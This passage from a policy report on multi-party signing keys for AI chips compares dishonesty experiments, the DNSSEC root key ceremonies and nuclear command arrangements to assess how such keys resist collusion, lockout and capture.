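- **Deception by the experimenters:** groups scored 28 points lower in studies that misled participants, possibly because some suspected that their answers were not private.

In the meta-analysis, groups of three were no more or less honest than groups of two. Whether all members earned the same amount also made no clear difference, which seems to conflict with Weisel and Shalvi. However, the meta-analysis put every unequal arrangement into one category, even though a partner who earns less from a lie has a different incentive from one who earns nothing from it. The fixed-pay result also held up in Nottingham.

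These averages should be read cautiously because the studies differ so much. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, criticised an earlier meta-analysis of dishonesty for combining experiments that could not be meaningfully compared, even among those that all used coin flips. Leib and colleagues estimate that about 97% of the variation in their own results came from something other than sampling error. A difference between two sets of studies may therefore have causes that the researchers did not measure.

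### Why a partner can make cheating easier

When both players profit from a lie, they have an excuse for telling it, because helping a partner can feel generous. The B players who lied when their own pay was fixed at €1 fit this explanation, since they gained nothing from lying.

The dice games give strong evidence that players conform to their partners' behavior. Leib and colleagues found that 68% of B players reported a match in every round when A reported a six in every round, compared with 26% when A did not. Lying also increased as the games went on. However, choosing honest people helps. In an experiment by Gross and De Dreu that the meta-analysis included, pairs of people who had shown that they followed rules scored 16%, compared with 41% for pairs of rule-breakers.

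Partners who can talk can persuade each other, as in the Munich experiment, or simply settle on the same answer, as in Horten's study. They can also argue for honesty, but such arguments rarely prevailed in the Munich experiment.

Shared blame has less support as an explanation. If people cheat because a group dilutes their responsibility, larger groups should cheat more, but groups of three did not. Schikora's bribers also sent more when two officials split the money, an average of 4.15 tokens instead of 3.18. Schikora suggests that the extra compensated the officials for the moral burden, which both bore in full. The bribers could also have sent more simply because each official received only half.

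### From students to judges

The percentages in these experiments are not a sound basis for predicting how often judges or agency heads would misuse a key. Most participants were young, and the most anyone could gain in any treatment in the meta-analysis was $50. A faction could offer a signer far more, including a promotion. The Nottingham finding that doubling a few pounds made no difference is poor evidence about sums that could change someone's life.

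Secrecy is another difference. Leib and colleagues included only games without penalties for lying, and Schikora's players were anonymous, whereas a judge who signs a published policy update risks disgrace, removal and perhaps prison. The games more closely resemble a few signers secretly extending a licence for a favoured data centre. The low score in the field is also only weak evidence that people behave better outside the laboratory, because nearly all those studies ran laboratory games in other places. Only two treatments observed everyday behaviour, by checking whether restaurant diners returned excess change.

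Other differences could make real signers behave worse than the students did. The students were usually strangers, while signers may have spent years in the same party. Signers may also believe that a harmful update is good for the country, which gives them a better excuse for approving it than the few euros the students could gain. Nobody threatened the students, so the experiments provide no evidence about coercion.

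The comparisons between conditions are more useful than the totals. A second signature offers much less protection if the signers agree on an answer first. To prevent this, each signer could study an update alone and record a binding vote before discussing it. In Schikora's experiment, counting the first choices would have limited corrupt deals to 22–24% instead of 42–47%, assuming people would have made the same choices knowing they were final. A multi-signature list suits this procedure because each signer can work separately. However, one signer's misunderstanding could block a good update, so the state would need an open way to revise and resubmit it. It would also be hard to stop signers from talking privately beforehand.

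A signer who hears of a corrupt deal also needs a safe way to expose it. *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026) describes a bribery game in which a monitor has to pay to report a bribe attempt, and a report has only a 50% chance of getting the briber fined. The designers wanted reporting to be as unattractive as it often is in real life. In Scientific American, Leib suggests forgiving whistleblowers for their own part in the wrongdoing. For a policy key, that could mean immunity for the first signer who reveals a secret agreement, so that every signer who joined one would have to worry that another would report it first.

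## How the DNSSEC root key is guarded and used

Since 2010, the people who activate the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, have done so on camera while following a published script. These sessions, known as key ceremonies, are probably the closest working model for the routine use of a policy key. They differ from the bribery and dice games, in which most approvers made their choices in private.

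### Why one key anchors the directory

When someone types a web address, a computer called a resolver looks up the matching numerical address. It starts at the root zone, which lists the servers for each top-level domain such as .com or .jp, and follows the directions down to the individual site. The original Domain Name System (DNS) had no strong way to tell a genuine answer from a forged one, so the DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add signatures. Each level publishes a hash of the next level's key, so a resolver that holds one trusted public key for the root, called a trust anchor, can check a chain of signatures down to any domain that uses DNSSEC.

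The root has two kinds of key. The key signing key, or KSK, is the trust anchor and signs only the root's list of public keys. The zone signing key, or ZSK, appears on that list and signs the directory entries. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the non-profit ICANN, operates the KSK. The American company Verisign holds the ZSK and produces the signed root zone. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) forbids anyone who helps control one of these keys from helping to control the other.

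At a ceremony, PTI approves the ZSKs that Verisign will use for the next three months. Verisign then signs the root zone every day by a semi-automatic process, without involving the people who guard the KSK. Someone who captured the ZSK could therefore sign false entries without attending a ceremony. A chip scheme would have the same weak point if a closely guarded policy key only authorized a more convenient key to issue the licences.

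### A signing ceremony

PTI runs two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each has several hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that store the KSK and sign with it internally. The private key leaves an HSM only in encrypted form, as a backup. PTI usually holds four ceremonies a year, according to *Root KSK Ceremonies*, which it publishes under the name IANA (Internet Assigned Numbers Authority). The 62nd ceremony was in August 2026.

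A routine ceremony works like this:

1. Verisign sends PTI the public keys it plans to use in the next quarter. PTI confirms the file's hash through a separate channel, such as a phone call, and carries the file on removable media to a signing computer with no network connection.
2. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together. Each must pass two forms of authentication.
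3. Two safe controllers, one from each of two pairs, open the safes that hold the HSMs and the credentials for activating them.
4. At least three of the site's seven Crypto Officers, who are volunteers from outside the organization, unlock their safe deposit boxes. Each box contains a credential in a numbered, tamper-evident bag.
5. The officers' three credentials go into the HSM one at a time, with a PIN. The HSM is now ready to sign.
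6. The software checks Verisign's file, and the HSM signs nine sets of keys, one for each ten-day slot in the quarter. Each signature lasts 21 days, so consecutive ones overlap.
7. The officers switch off the HSM, preferably with credentials they did not use to activate it. The volunteers suggested this as a way to check that the spare credentials work.

The participants then seal everything in bags and return it to the safes. According to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (2020), a ceremony takes a few hours, everyone checks each step, and the public can watch a live broadcast. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* links to the scripts, audit logs and photographs. An accounting firm independent of PTI, ICANN and Verisign also examines the controls every year. In June 2026, IANA (2026) announced the sixteenth consecutive audit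 without an exception.

Signing requires at least seven people in four roles. According to PTI, the rules keep the chance of finding a colluding group below one in a million if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. At that rate, the chance for a single ceremony team is about one in 11 million. This is the product of three probabilities: 0.38% that at least three of seven officers are dishonest, 0.95% that each pair of safe controllers includes a dishonest one, and 0.25% that the administrator and the witness are both dishonest.

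That figure holds only if people turn dishonest independently, but the administrator, the witness and the safe controllers all work for PTI or ICANN. If management could direct all of them, the only remaining protection would be the officers' 0.38%, or about one chance in 270. As with the nine-signer rules, extra roles add little protection when most of the people in them work for the same employer.

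### What the volunteers can prevent

Each Crypto Officer holds a metal key to one safe deposit box, not the "keys to the internet" that news stories sometimes describe. The box is inside PTI's safe in PTI's building, and the officer never takes home the credential it contains.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists seven officers for each site and excludes anyone directly affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. The 14 officers come from 13 countries, and only one is listed under the United States. Three willing officers at either site are enough to activate an HSM and sign, so blocking one site would take five refusals and blocking both would take ten. The arrangement therefore protects better against lockout than against capture.

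A second group of volunteers, the seven Recovery Key Share Holders, keep their credentials themselves, in sealed bags in different parts of the world. Any five of them can rebuild the key that decrypts the backups of the KSK, but they cannot sign anything with it because PTI holds the encrypted backups. PTI cannot restore a backup without the help of five holders, so three could prevent recovery by refusing. Their refusal would matter only if PTI had lost the working copies in its HSMs.

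Neither group does threshold signing of the kind FROST provides. Every working HSM contains the whole private key, and PTI splits only the data that activates it. Three kinds of control protect the key, and they fail in different ways.

| Control | How it protects the key | How the operator might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic threshold | An HSM signs only after three credentials activate it | Obtain three credentials and the PIN |
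| Physical access | Several staff roles must open the room and safes, and each officer has the key to one box | Order the staff to cooperate and force open three boxes |
| Witnessing | Officers, viewers and auditors compare events with the script and inspect the seals | Sign outside a ceremony and hide the traces |

The HSM requires a set number of credentials but does not check that different people present them. If PTI's management controlled all the relevant staff, they could reach an HSM and break into three boxes without any volunteer's help. They would still need the PIN, but PTI refers at one point to the officers' "common PIN", so it may not be much of an obstacle to insiders. With the HSM active, they could sign a false ZSK and use it to sign false directory entries. They would then have to get those entries to their victims, because 12 separate organizations run the root servers.

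Such a break-in would probably leave damaged boxes, broken seals and gaps in the video or logs. But the officers might not see the damage for months, because the ceremonies alternate between the sites and each group normally meets about twice a year. Discovering the break-in would not cancel any signatures already made. On an AI chip, six months would be enough to install a hostile update, change the list of signers and let every licence under the old rules expire.

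The officers are therefore mainly witnesses. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* assigns them to tell the wider internet community how the ceremony went, and a public refusal by several of them would be hard for PTI to explain away. But a court or an opposition party that held a policy key on the same terms could only warn the public, not stop a government that controlled the building. To have a veto, it would need to keep its own signing device on its own premises.

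### The jammed safe and the pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff in El Segundo could not open one of the two safes because part of its lock would not retract. Some participants had already flown in. *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) announced the postponement on behalf of PTI and raised the possibility of moving the ceremony to Culpeper, which has a complete replica of the facility. PTI briefed the volunteers on its repair plan the next day (Davies, 2020, *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40*).

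Workers started on the safe on Friday morning. By Saturday afternoon they had opened it and were fitting a new lock. *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (Davies, 2020) set a new start time just over three days after the original. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said the fault posed no risk to the material in the safe. But the repair shows that, even without a working lock, a determined crew can get into one of these safes in less than two days.

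The delay was harmless because PTI signs well in advance. A February ceremony covers the quarter that begins on 1 April, so PTI had seven weeks to spare when it found the fault. The current rules require every ceremony to take place at least 33 days before the quarter begins. A chip authority that issued three-month licences could also sign them early, so that a broken lock or a sick judge would not stop any data centres.

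The next ceremony posed a harder problem, because in spring 2020 the pandemic stopped nearly everyone from travelling at once. Having two sites with seven officers each was good protection against separate accidents, but not against a shared one. If each officer had an independent 10% chance of being unavailable, the chance that five or more of the seven would be missing at each site would be about three in 100 million.

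Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* describes the plan for the 23 April 2020 ceremony. ICANN moved it from Culpeper to El Segundo, cut the agenda and limited attendance to a minimum number of staff. Four volunteers had sent in their safe deposit keys for staff to use on their behalf. The HSM would still require three credentials, but staff would have access to enough of them to activate it themselves. The only other checks on staff would be the volunteers' consent and any remote observers.

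PTI had changed its rules 16 days earlier, in an edition of the practice statement dated 7 April 2020. This edition introduced "variances", which let PTI depart from its procedural and technical controls after declaring a disaster. PTI must limit them to what signing requires, document them and tell the community, but it needs consent only from its own management. The edition also allowed signatures to be prepared further ahead than usual. The committee that approves changes to the statement consists of PTI and ICANN representatives, so the volunteers have no vote on the rules that define their role.

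These were sensible responses to an emergency, and PTI announced the new arrangements publicly. In-person ceremonies did not return to normal until 2022 (Wessels and Arends, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, 2026). IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) now has separate instructions for times when the Crypto Officers are unavailable.

A faction could exploit the same flexibility in a policy key by declaring an emergency, asking the signers to send in their credentials, and then keeping the credentials. A multi-signature list would make that request unnecessary, because its signers never have to meet. The chip should also check that any emergency rule has been followed, so that management can't suspend the rule.

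### Replacing the key

A trust anchor has to change from time to time, and millions of devices have to learn the new one. Many resolvers do this automatically. When a new public key appears in the root zone with a valid signature from the old key, the resolver starts a timer and trusts the new key only after seeing it for 30 days. DNSSEC therefore already uses the kind of delay proposed earlier for policy updates, which forces a coercer to keep up the pressure for a month.

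ICANN planned the first key change for October 2017 but postponed it by a year because data from resolvers suggested that some were not ready. It then intended to change the key every three years, but the pandemic disrupted that schedule. PTI generated a replacement in 2023 but abandoned it, because the manufacturer was ending support for the HSMs and the key would have outlived them. PTI bought HSMs from another vendor and generated a new key, KSK-2024, in April 2024. The keys created in 2010 and 2016 each signed for about eight years, although the practice statement calls for a change after five.

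The new key entered the root zone in January 2025. Wessels and Arends found that by July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their trust anchors had adopted it. It replaced the old key on 11 October 2026 (IANA, *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*). Four days later, ICANN said that the change had gone as planned and that it was evaluating reports of some affected systems, according to a notice from the Japanese domain registry (JPRS, *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026).

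Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major outages but gives two examples of smaller ones. One administrator reported that mail got stuck on servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system. The owner of an Asus router reported that its firmware contained only the old key, so lookups failed when the router checked signatures. PTI plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it from the root zone on 22 March.

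The router is the example most relevant to AI chips. Its owner can switch off the signature check and keep using it, but a chip that required a signature from a retired key would slow down or stop. Chips stored in a warehouse during the handover would have the same trouble, because they would never receive the old key's endorsement of the new one. A chip authority would have to keep the old key usable for years or give owners some other secure way to install the new one.

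PTI also has a plan for losing the KSK altogether. Verisign would still have signatures for at least 33 days. PTI would publish a replacement trust anchor within 48 hours and give resolver operators at least 30 days to install it by hand. Any resolver without the new anchor would stop working until somebody installed it. The plan depends on owners being free to change the key their machines trust, which a policy key is meant to prevent.

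The next change will also replace the algorithm. In February 2026, ICANN proposed moving from RSA signatures to ECDSA, an elliptic-curve scheme with smaller signatures. Both kinds of KSK would be in the root zone for about two years. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) summarizes 12 public comments, most of them supportive. Four people objected to parts of the plan, particularly a temporary cut in the length of Verisign's RSA keys from 2,048 to 1,536 bits. The shorter keys are meant to keep responses small while the root carries both kinds of signature. ICANN kept the plan unchanged but promised to publish criteria for moving between phases. It expects to start in the second quarter of 2027 and remove the old RSA key in 2029.

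ECDSA gives no better protection than RSA against a large quantum computer, so the root will need another new algorithm later. Resolvers can receive it as a software update, but chip designers cannot assume the same of their chips.

Some of the comments concerned signatures that PTI makes in advance and may never use. A ceremony can produce several alternative sets, so that Verisign can move to the next phase of a key change, stay in the current one or go back. Two commenters worried that someone could reuse an old set after the root had moved on, and another called the practice "cryptographic stockpiling". ICANN replied that it already worked this way under established controls, and agreed to consider the concerns. For AI chips, a stock of signed licences would reduce the risk of lockout, but it would also let whoever held it keep a favoured data centre running after the signers had changed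 their minds.

### The United States as an approver

The US government used to have a formal role in both the key and the contents of the root zone. When ICANN first prepared to sign the root, it operated the KSK on behalf of the Department of Commerce, according to *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* (DNSSEC Deployment Initiative, 2010). The first version of the rulebook, *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (Ljunggren, Okubo and colleagues, 2010), referred to the department's "specific requirements" for managing the keys.

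The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, also approved changes to the root zone itself. If a country wanted to move its top-level domain to new servers, ICANN checked the request and passed it to the NTIA. Verisign made the change only after the NTIA authorized it. The agency's veto came from the government's agreements with ICANN and Verisign, not from a share of the KSK, which signs keys rather than directory entries.

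In March 2014 the NTIA announced that it intended to hand over this role to the internet community, on condition that no government or intergovernmental body replaced it. The NTIA's contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016, and PTI took over the root functions the same day. According to PTI, the government's role in operating the KSK also ended then.

Resolvers could not detect any of this. The key created in 2010 kept signing until October 2018, two years after the government left. An approver whose power rests on a contract or statute can lose its role without any change to the signatures that machines check. The government gave up its role voluntarily after a long public process, so the case does not show how a hostile removal would go. Still, a court with a legal right to be consulted but no policy key could also lose its role without the chips detecting it.

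The operation remains under one legal system. Both sites are in the United States, as are PTI and Verisign, and California law governs the practice statement. Thirteen of the 14 Crypto Officers are listed under other countries, but their boxes are in El Segundo and Culpeper, where American courts and police can reach them. Spreading the officers across countries makes a private conspiracy harder to arrange, but it protects much less against an order from the government with jurisdiction over the buildings.

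### How far the example carries over

A chip authority could copy the ceremony almost unchanged for routine renewals. The quarterly schedule matches the three-month licences in the flexHEG proposal. About a month before the old licences expired, the signers could meet, read out the hash of the new file and sign it on a live broadcast. Owners could then check that their chips had received the same file. This would work best with a single licence covering every chip, or one published list of devices, because an audience would find it much harder to follow the signing of thousands of separate licences.

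A broadcast covers only the signatures made during it. The signature-numbering hardware described earlier could help expose a secret exemption if every signing device displayed its signature total at the start of each ceremony.

The Crypto Officers confirm that the right people used the right equipment on the right file. They do not decide whether .com should exist or who should run it, since ICANN settles such questions elsewhere and the KSK signs only a list of keys. By contrast, a signer of a policy update has to judge whether thousands of lines of code would hurt a rival company or report its users to the police. A judge serving as a signer could watch a flawless ceremony, confirm every hash and still approve a hidden exemption, so the judge needs independent engineers and time to study the code before the ceremony begins.

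DNSSEC users can also stop relying on the root key, an option that the owner of an AI chip with a policy key does not have. IETF's *Root Zone Trust Anchor Publication* (2025) notes that the reason for trusting a trust anchor lies outside the DNSSEC protocol. Whoever runs a resolver decides which key to install. If PTI signed false entries, Google, Cloudflare and the large internet providers could switch to another key or stop checking signatures, and the change would apply to their users automatically. This would be disruptive, but the possibility gives PTI a strong reason to behave well and leaves a faction with less to gain from capturing the KSK.

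Sixteen clean audits are good evidence that an organization can run careful ceremonies for many years, but weak evidence that those ceremonies would withstand a government that badly wanted the key. This is because the accountants test whether PTI follows its own rules, and nobody is known to have made a serious political attempt to seize the KSK.

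## How nuclear command divides control, and where it does not

Nuclear-armed states, unlike the operators of the DNSSEC root key, have always had to plan for serious attempts to seize control. They want their weapons always to work when the right person gives the order, and never otherwise. Specialists call the tension between these aims the always/never dilemma, and it resembles the one between lockout and capture.

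In the United States, no soldier or technician may work on a nuclear weapon alone, and no single officer can launch a missile. The president, however, can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. Most of the public evidence about nuclear command comes from the United States, because other nuclear states have revealed much less about their systems.

### Locks on weapons held by allies

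By about 1960 the United States had placed many nuclear weapons in Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war. American troops had formal custody of them, but a congressional committee that inspected the bases found that custody could mean very little. According to the usual account, the inspectors saw an allied pilot sitting in an aircraft that was ready to take off with a working nuclear weapon. The only American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot left without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist on the visit, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

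The Thor missiles based in England from 1959 to 1963 had a dual-key arrangement. They needed a British officer's key to launch and an American officer's key to arm the warhead, so either government could prevent their use.

Britain had much less success in getting a veto by written agreement. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how successive presidents avoided binding promises. A wartime agreement had required each country to get the other's consent before using atomic weapons against anyone else, but it lapsed in 1946. In 1952 the Truman administration agreed only that using British bases in an emergency would be a joint decision "in light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". NATO's 1962 guidelines promised consultation if time permitted. Both commitments depended on circumstances, while an officer with a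 key could refuse regardless of them.

A physical veto still depends on who controls the equipment. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Turkey controlled the Jupiter missiles on its soil and the United States controlled their warheads. President Kennedy still worried about an unauthorized launch, so he had the American commander there told to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission.

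The longer-term answer was the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that keeps a weapon from being armed without the right code. In June 1962 Kennedy's National Security Action Memorandum 160 committed the United States to fitting these locks to the nuclear weapons it assigned to NATO, whether American or allied forces held them. The armed forces had resisted the idea but came to accept it, partly because the locks would let them scatter weapons in a crisis, out of reach of an enemy attack, without losing control of them.

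The earliest permissive action links (PALs) were three-digit mechanical combination locks. A later four-digit version let two people each know half the code. This division is cruder than Shamir's because each person learns half the secret, whereas a single Shamir share reveals nothing about it. Electronic locks followed, with six-digit and eventually 12-digit codes and a limit on wrong attempts. Some accepted different codes for different groups of weapons, or a command to disable the weapon. Designers also aimed to build the weapons so that tampering would make them useless.

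The locks spread slowly. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, the US defence secretary learned that many short-range weapons still had no PAL, and installing the rest took another two years. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks. Submarines took longer still. Knight-Boyle notes that until 1997 some crews that had lost contact with their commanders could still physically launch their missiles, although they had no authority to do so.

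A permissive action link (PAL) separates possession from control, as a policy key would. The ally has the bomb and the customer has the chip, but neither can use what it has without something that another party supplies. The main difference is that a policy key's signature can be sent openly, while a PAL code is a secret that anyone who handles it on the way to the weapon could copy.

### Two officers and five crews

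The American two-person rule applies whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, so a sentry who cannot tell maintenance from sabotage does not count. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, adds that Russia's nuclear guard forces use a three-man rule.

Launching land-based missiles takes more people. Knight-Boyle describes the process for a squadron of 50 missiles, which has five launch crews of two officers each:

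1. A command centre broadcasts an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Each crew opens a safe and compares the authentication codes with a sealed set kept inside.
3. Each crew enters the plan and unlocks the missiles. At the set time, its two officers turn their keys together, which counts as one vote.
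4. Two votes out of five launch the missiles.

This is a two-of-five rule in which each signer is a two-officer crew, and both officers must agree. Knight-Boyle points out that six officers could refuse without stopping the launch, but this is true only if they make up three whole crews. Four officers could stop it if each belonged to a different crew. If every officer had an independent 10% chance of refusing, a valid order would fail about 0.6% of the time. The low threshold protects against lockout. The unlocking codes protect against capture because the crews do not have them until the order arrives.

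The two-person rule and threshold signing have different strengths. Two people in a room can watch each other, and either can object or physically intervene if the other starts to do something wrong. But they share a shift and a commander, and in the laboratory experiments, partners who could talk often settled on the same answer. Remote signers are harder to threaten or persuade together, but each may see only a file on a screen and cannot tell whether a colleague is signing freely.

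The missile system combines the two methods by putting a pair of officers in each launch centre and placing the centres far apart. The same approach could protect a policy key. Each institution would keep its signing device in a room that nobody may enter alone, and the chip would require signatures from several institutions.

The crews cannot contribute judgement about whether an order should be carried out. All five receive the same message, and officers in an underground bunker have almost no information about why the order was given. Knight-Boyle concludes that they have no basis for deciding whether it is lawful. The ten officers can check that the order is genuine but not whether it is wise. Adding more signers to a chip policy update would likewise add no judgement if they confirmed only that the update came from the right ministry.

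### One person at the top

President Truman took personal control of atomic weapons to restrain their use. He had played a mostly passive part in the decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. On 10 August 1945, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, the army's chief of staff ordered that nobody use the next bomb on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1948 he said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop an atomic bomb. The president's control became formal policy that September.

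As Soviet forces grew, speed became the main reason for leaving the decision to one person. Experts estimate that a president who learned of an incoming missile attack would have less than ten minutes to choose a response.

The same concern led some presidents to share their authority with commanders. This reduced the risk of lockout by increasing the number of people who could start a nuclear war. Eisenhower allowed certain officers to use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they could not reach him in time. Standing orders also called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson's advisers persuaded him to cut these orders back in 1968, and the last known delegation of this kind apparently ended in 1992.

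Today a military aide follows the president with a briefcase that contains strike options and communications equipment. To give an order, the president contacts a command centre and proves his identity with a code from a card. The centre can send the launch message about a minute later. The president may consult advisers but does not need their consent. Everyone further down the chain authenticates the order but has no vote on it.

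Officers have a legal duty to refuse unlawful orders. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers who received an unexplained launch order would ask questions and bring in senior officials. He thought it implausible that they would carry out an illegal order. *The President and the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2016) expresses much less confidence that officers would refuse, because their drills teach them to carry out orders quickly and without question. Wellerstein, a nuclear historian, cites Major Harold Hering, who lost his Air Force career after asking in 1973 how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. An officer who wrongly refuses a lawful order risks prison or, in wartime, execution.

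Senior officials have occasionally tried to insert themselves into the nuclear chain of command. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, is said to have told commanders in 1974 to check any nuclear order from President Nixon with him or the secretary of state. Knight-Boyle accepts this account, but Wellerstein calls it unsubstantiated. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, asked those involved in nuclear command to call him if President Trump gave a launch order. Knight-Boyle notes that the officers below them would have had no obligation to obey either man.

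Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, examines the arguments for a single decider. One is speed, which matters most if a country must launch its missiles before an attack destroys them. Some experts reply that the United States could absorb an attack and retaliate with the weapons that survived. Another argument is that if two people must approve a launch, an enemy might hope to paralyse the country by killing one of them. The rule could allow one person to decide in defined emergencies, which would remove much of the incentive to kill an approver.

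Another argument for sole control, which Wellerstein traces to Plato, is that a ship needs a single captain. Plato used it to defend dictatorship, and many states have managed without a dictator. Civilian control does not require a single decision-maker either, since two civilians could share the authority. And if the country relies on generals to refuse a bad order, the military effectively holds a veto. Wellerstein asks why nobody makes this informal veto formal if people find it reassuring.

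### Who could be the second approver

Several American proposals would do so. They differ mainly in who would have to agree and whether the president could dismiss that person.

| Proposal | Whose approval the president would need | When it would apply | Could the president dismiss them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill by Ed Markey and Ted Lieu, reintroduced in 2025 | Congress | First use | No |
| Jeremy Stone, 1975 | Most members of a committee of congressional leaders | First use | No |
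| Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter, 2018 | The next two people in line for the presidency | Any use, if they can be reached in time | No |
| Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, 2017 | The defence secretary and the attorney general | Except under enemy attack | Yes |
| Bill by Scott Peters, 2025 | The defence secretary | First strike | Yes |

Wellerstein thinks Congress would never authorize a first strike, so requiring its consent amounts to a ban. Just asking for consent could also set off an international crisis. But individual members of Congress have often been more warlike than the president, so they might not always act as a restraint.

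Knight-Boyle raises the problem that a president might claim the authority to use any weapon in a war already under way. Presidents also often use force without asking Congress. In February 2026 President Trump attacked Iran without Congress's approval, according to Mascaro (2026), in *War powers debate intensifies after Trump orders attack on Iran*. Both houses voted in June to order American troops out of the war, but *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026) reports that the resolution lacked the force of law and the war went on. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, argued that the war had increased the risk of an unwise nuclear order.

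Certification by cabinet officers would be quicker, but officials could still disagree about whether an enemy attack was in progress. Certification would also give unelected people a veto over an elected president, which Knight-Boyle considers a democratic and constitutional problem. Any second approver might be dead, out of reach or unwilling to agree when the country needed to respond. Knight-Boyle tentatively concludes that sole authority may be the best available system while nuclear weapons exist, but offers this as a reason to eliminate them.

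The defence secretary serves at the president's pleasure, and Knight-Boyle doubts that a presidential appointee would be much of a check. The protection such an official gives depends on how quickly the president can find a replacement. In October 1973, when Nixon wanted to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate, the attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next official in line complied the same evening. A few hours' delay could be decisive in a nuclear crisis that lasts minutes, but it would hardly matter for a policy update, because a government that wanted to capture the chips could wait for a more obedient signer.

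A signer whom the president can dismiss is therefore a weaker check on a policy key than on a nuclear launch, unless the president still lacks the required signature after the dismissal. One way to ensure this is to make the chips reject a new signer's key for, say, 90 days, and to let only the other branches shorten the wait. The drawback is that the same delay would apply when a signer died or resigned voluntarily.

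Other countries have tried different arrangements, although Wellerstein warns that many of the details are uncertain:

- **Israel** may require both the prime minister and the defence minister to agree. When one person holds both posts, as has often happened, another minister takes the second role.
- **China** is believed to require the heads of two committees, but the same leader heads both.
- **Russia** gives authorization briefcases to the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, and at least two of the three must apparently take part. It is unclear whether the president has to be one of them.
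- **France**, in one published description, splits the codes between the president and a senior officer on the president's own staff.
- **Britain** leaves the decision to the prime minister and gives the military no discretion over it.

Israel's reported rule for combined posts would be worth copying. Without it, if a policy key needed signatures from a technology minister and a security minister, a prime minister who took over both ministries could provide both signatures alone, and the chip would accept them. Russia's arrangement has a different weakness if any two of the three can act, since two people the president appointed could outvote him, or he could order one of them to join him.

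### When people stop taking safeguards seriously

No unauthorized nuclear detonation is publicly known, but some of the safeguards against one may not have been operating. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that for years the Air Force set the code that unlocked its land-based missiles to eight zeros so that the lock could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using that code. If Blair was right, the commanders who disliked the lock obeyed the order to install it but made it ineffective.

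Missile crews have broken other rules. In 2013 the Air Force disciplined officers for leaving a launch centre's blast door open while one of the two people on duty slept. In 2014 it found that dozens of officers at a base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or kept quiet about others' cheating, although the two-person rule relies on officers to report each other's misconduct.

In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) argues that dedicated workers are often the ones who defeat security measures, because the measures get in the way of the job. They prop open locked doors and write down long passwords. Signers of a policy key might do something similar by storing all their devices in one office or lending their PINs to an assistant before a holiday. One assistant could then supply all five signatures the chip requires.

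Adding more people does not necessarily solve this. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire. Norman summarizes the three reasons:

- **Common-mode failure:** one event can defeat several safeguards that were supposed to be independent. Each new guard might also be the one who helps the thieves.
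- **Shirking:** people check less carefully when they know that others are checking too. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because its switches were upside down.
- **Overcompensation:** people who feel safer take greater risks.

Bunn showed how much the effect of shirking depends on the assumptions. In Sagan's example, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each extra guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead lowered it by 15% or 5% of its current value for each extra guard. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

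| Effect of each extra guard on everyone's individual chance | 1 guard | 2 guards | 3 guards | 4 guards | 5 guards | 6 guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 15 percentage points | 75% | 84% | 83% | 76% | 56% | 0% |
| Falls by 15% of its current value | 75% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| Falls by 5% of its current value | 75% | 92% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a second guard helps, but adding a sixth makes the whole force useless. Bunn finds this implausible because many sites employ large numbers of guards, and notes that a larger force also makes a two-person rule possible. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) later simulated the problem in *How a System Backfires*. In the simulation, common-mode errors could make extra guards counterproductive and shirking worsened the problem, but overcompensation alone did not cause a backfire.

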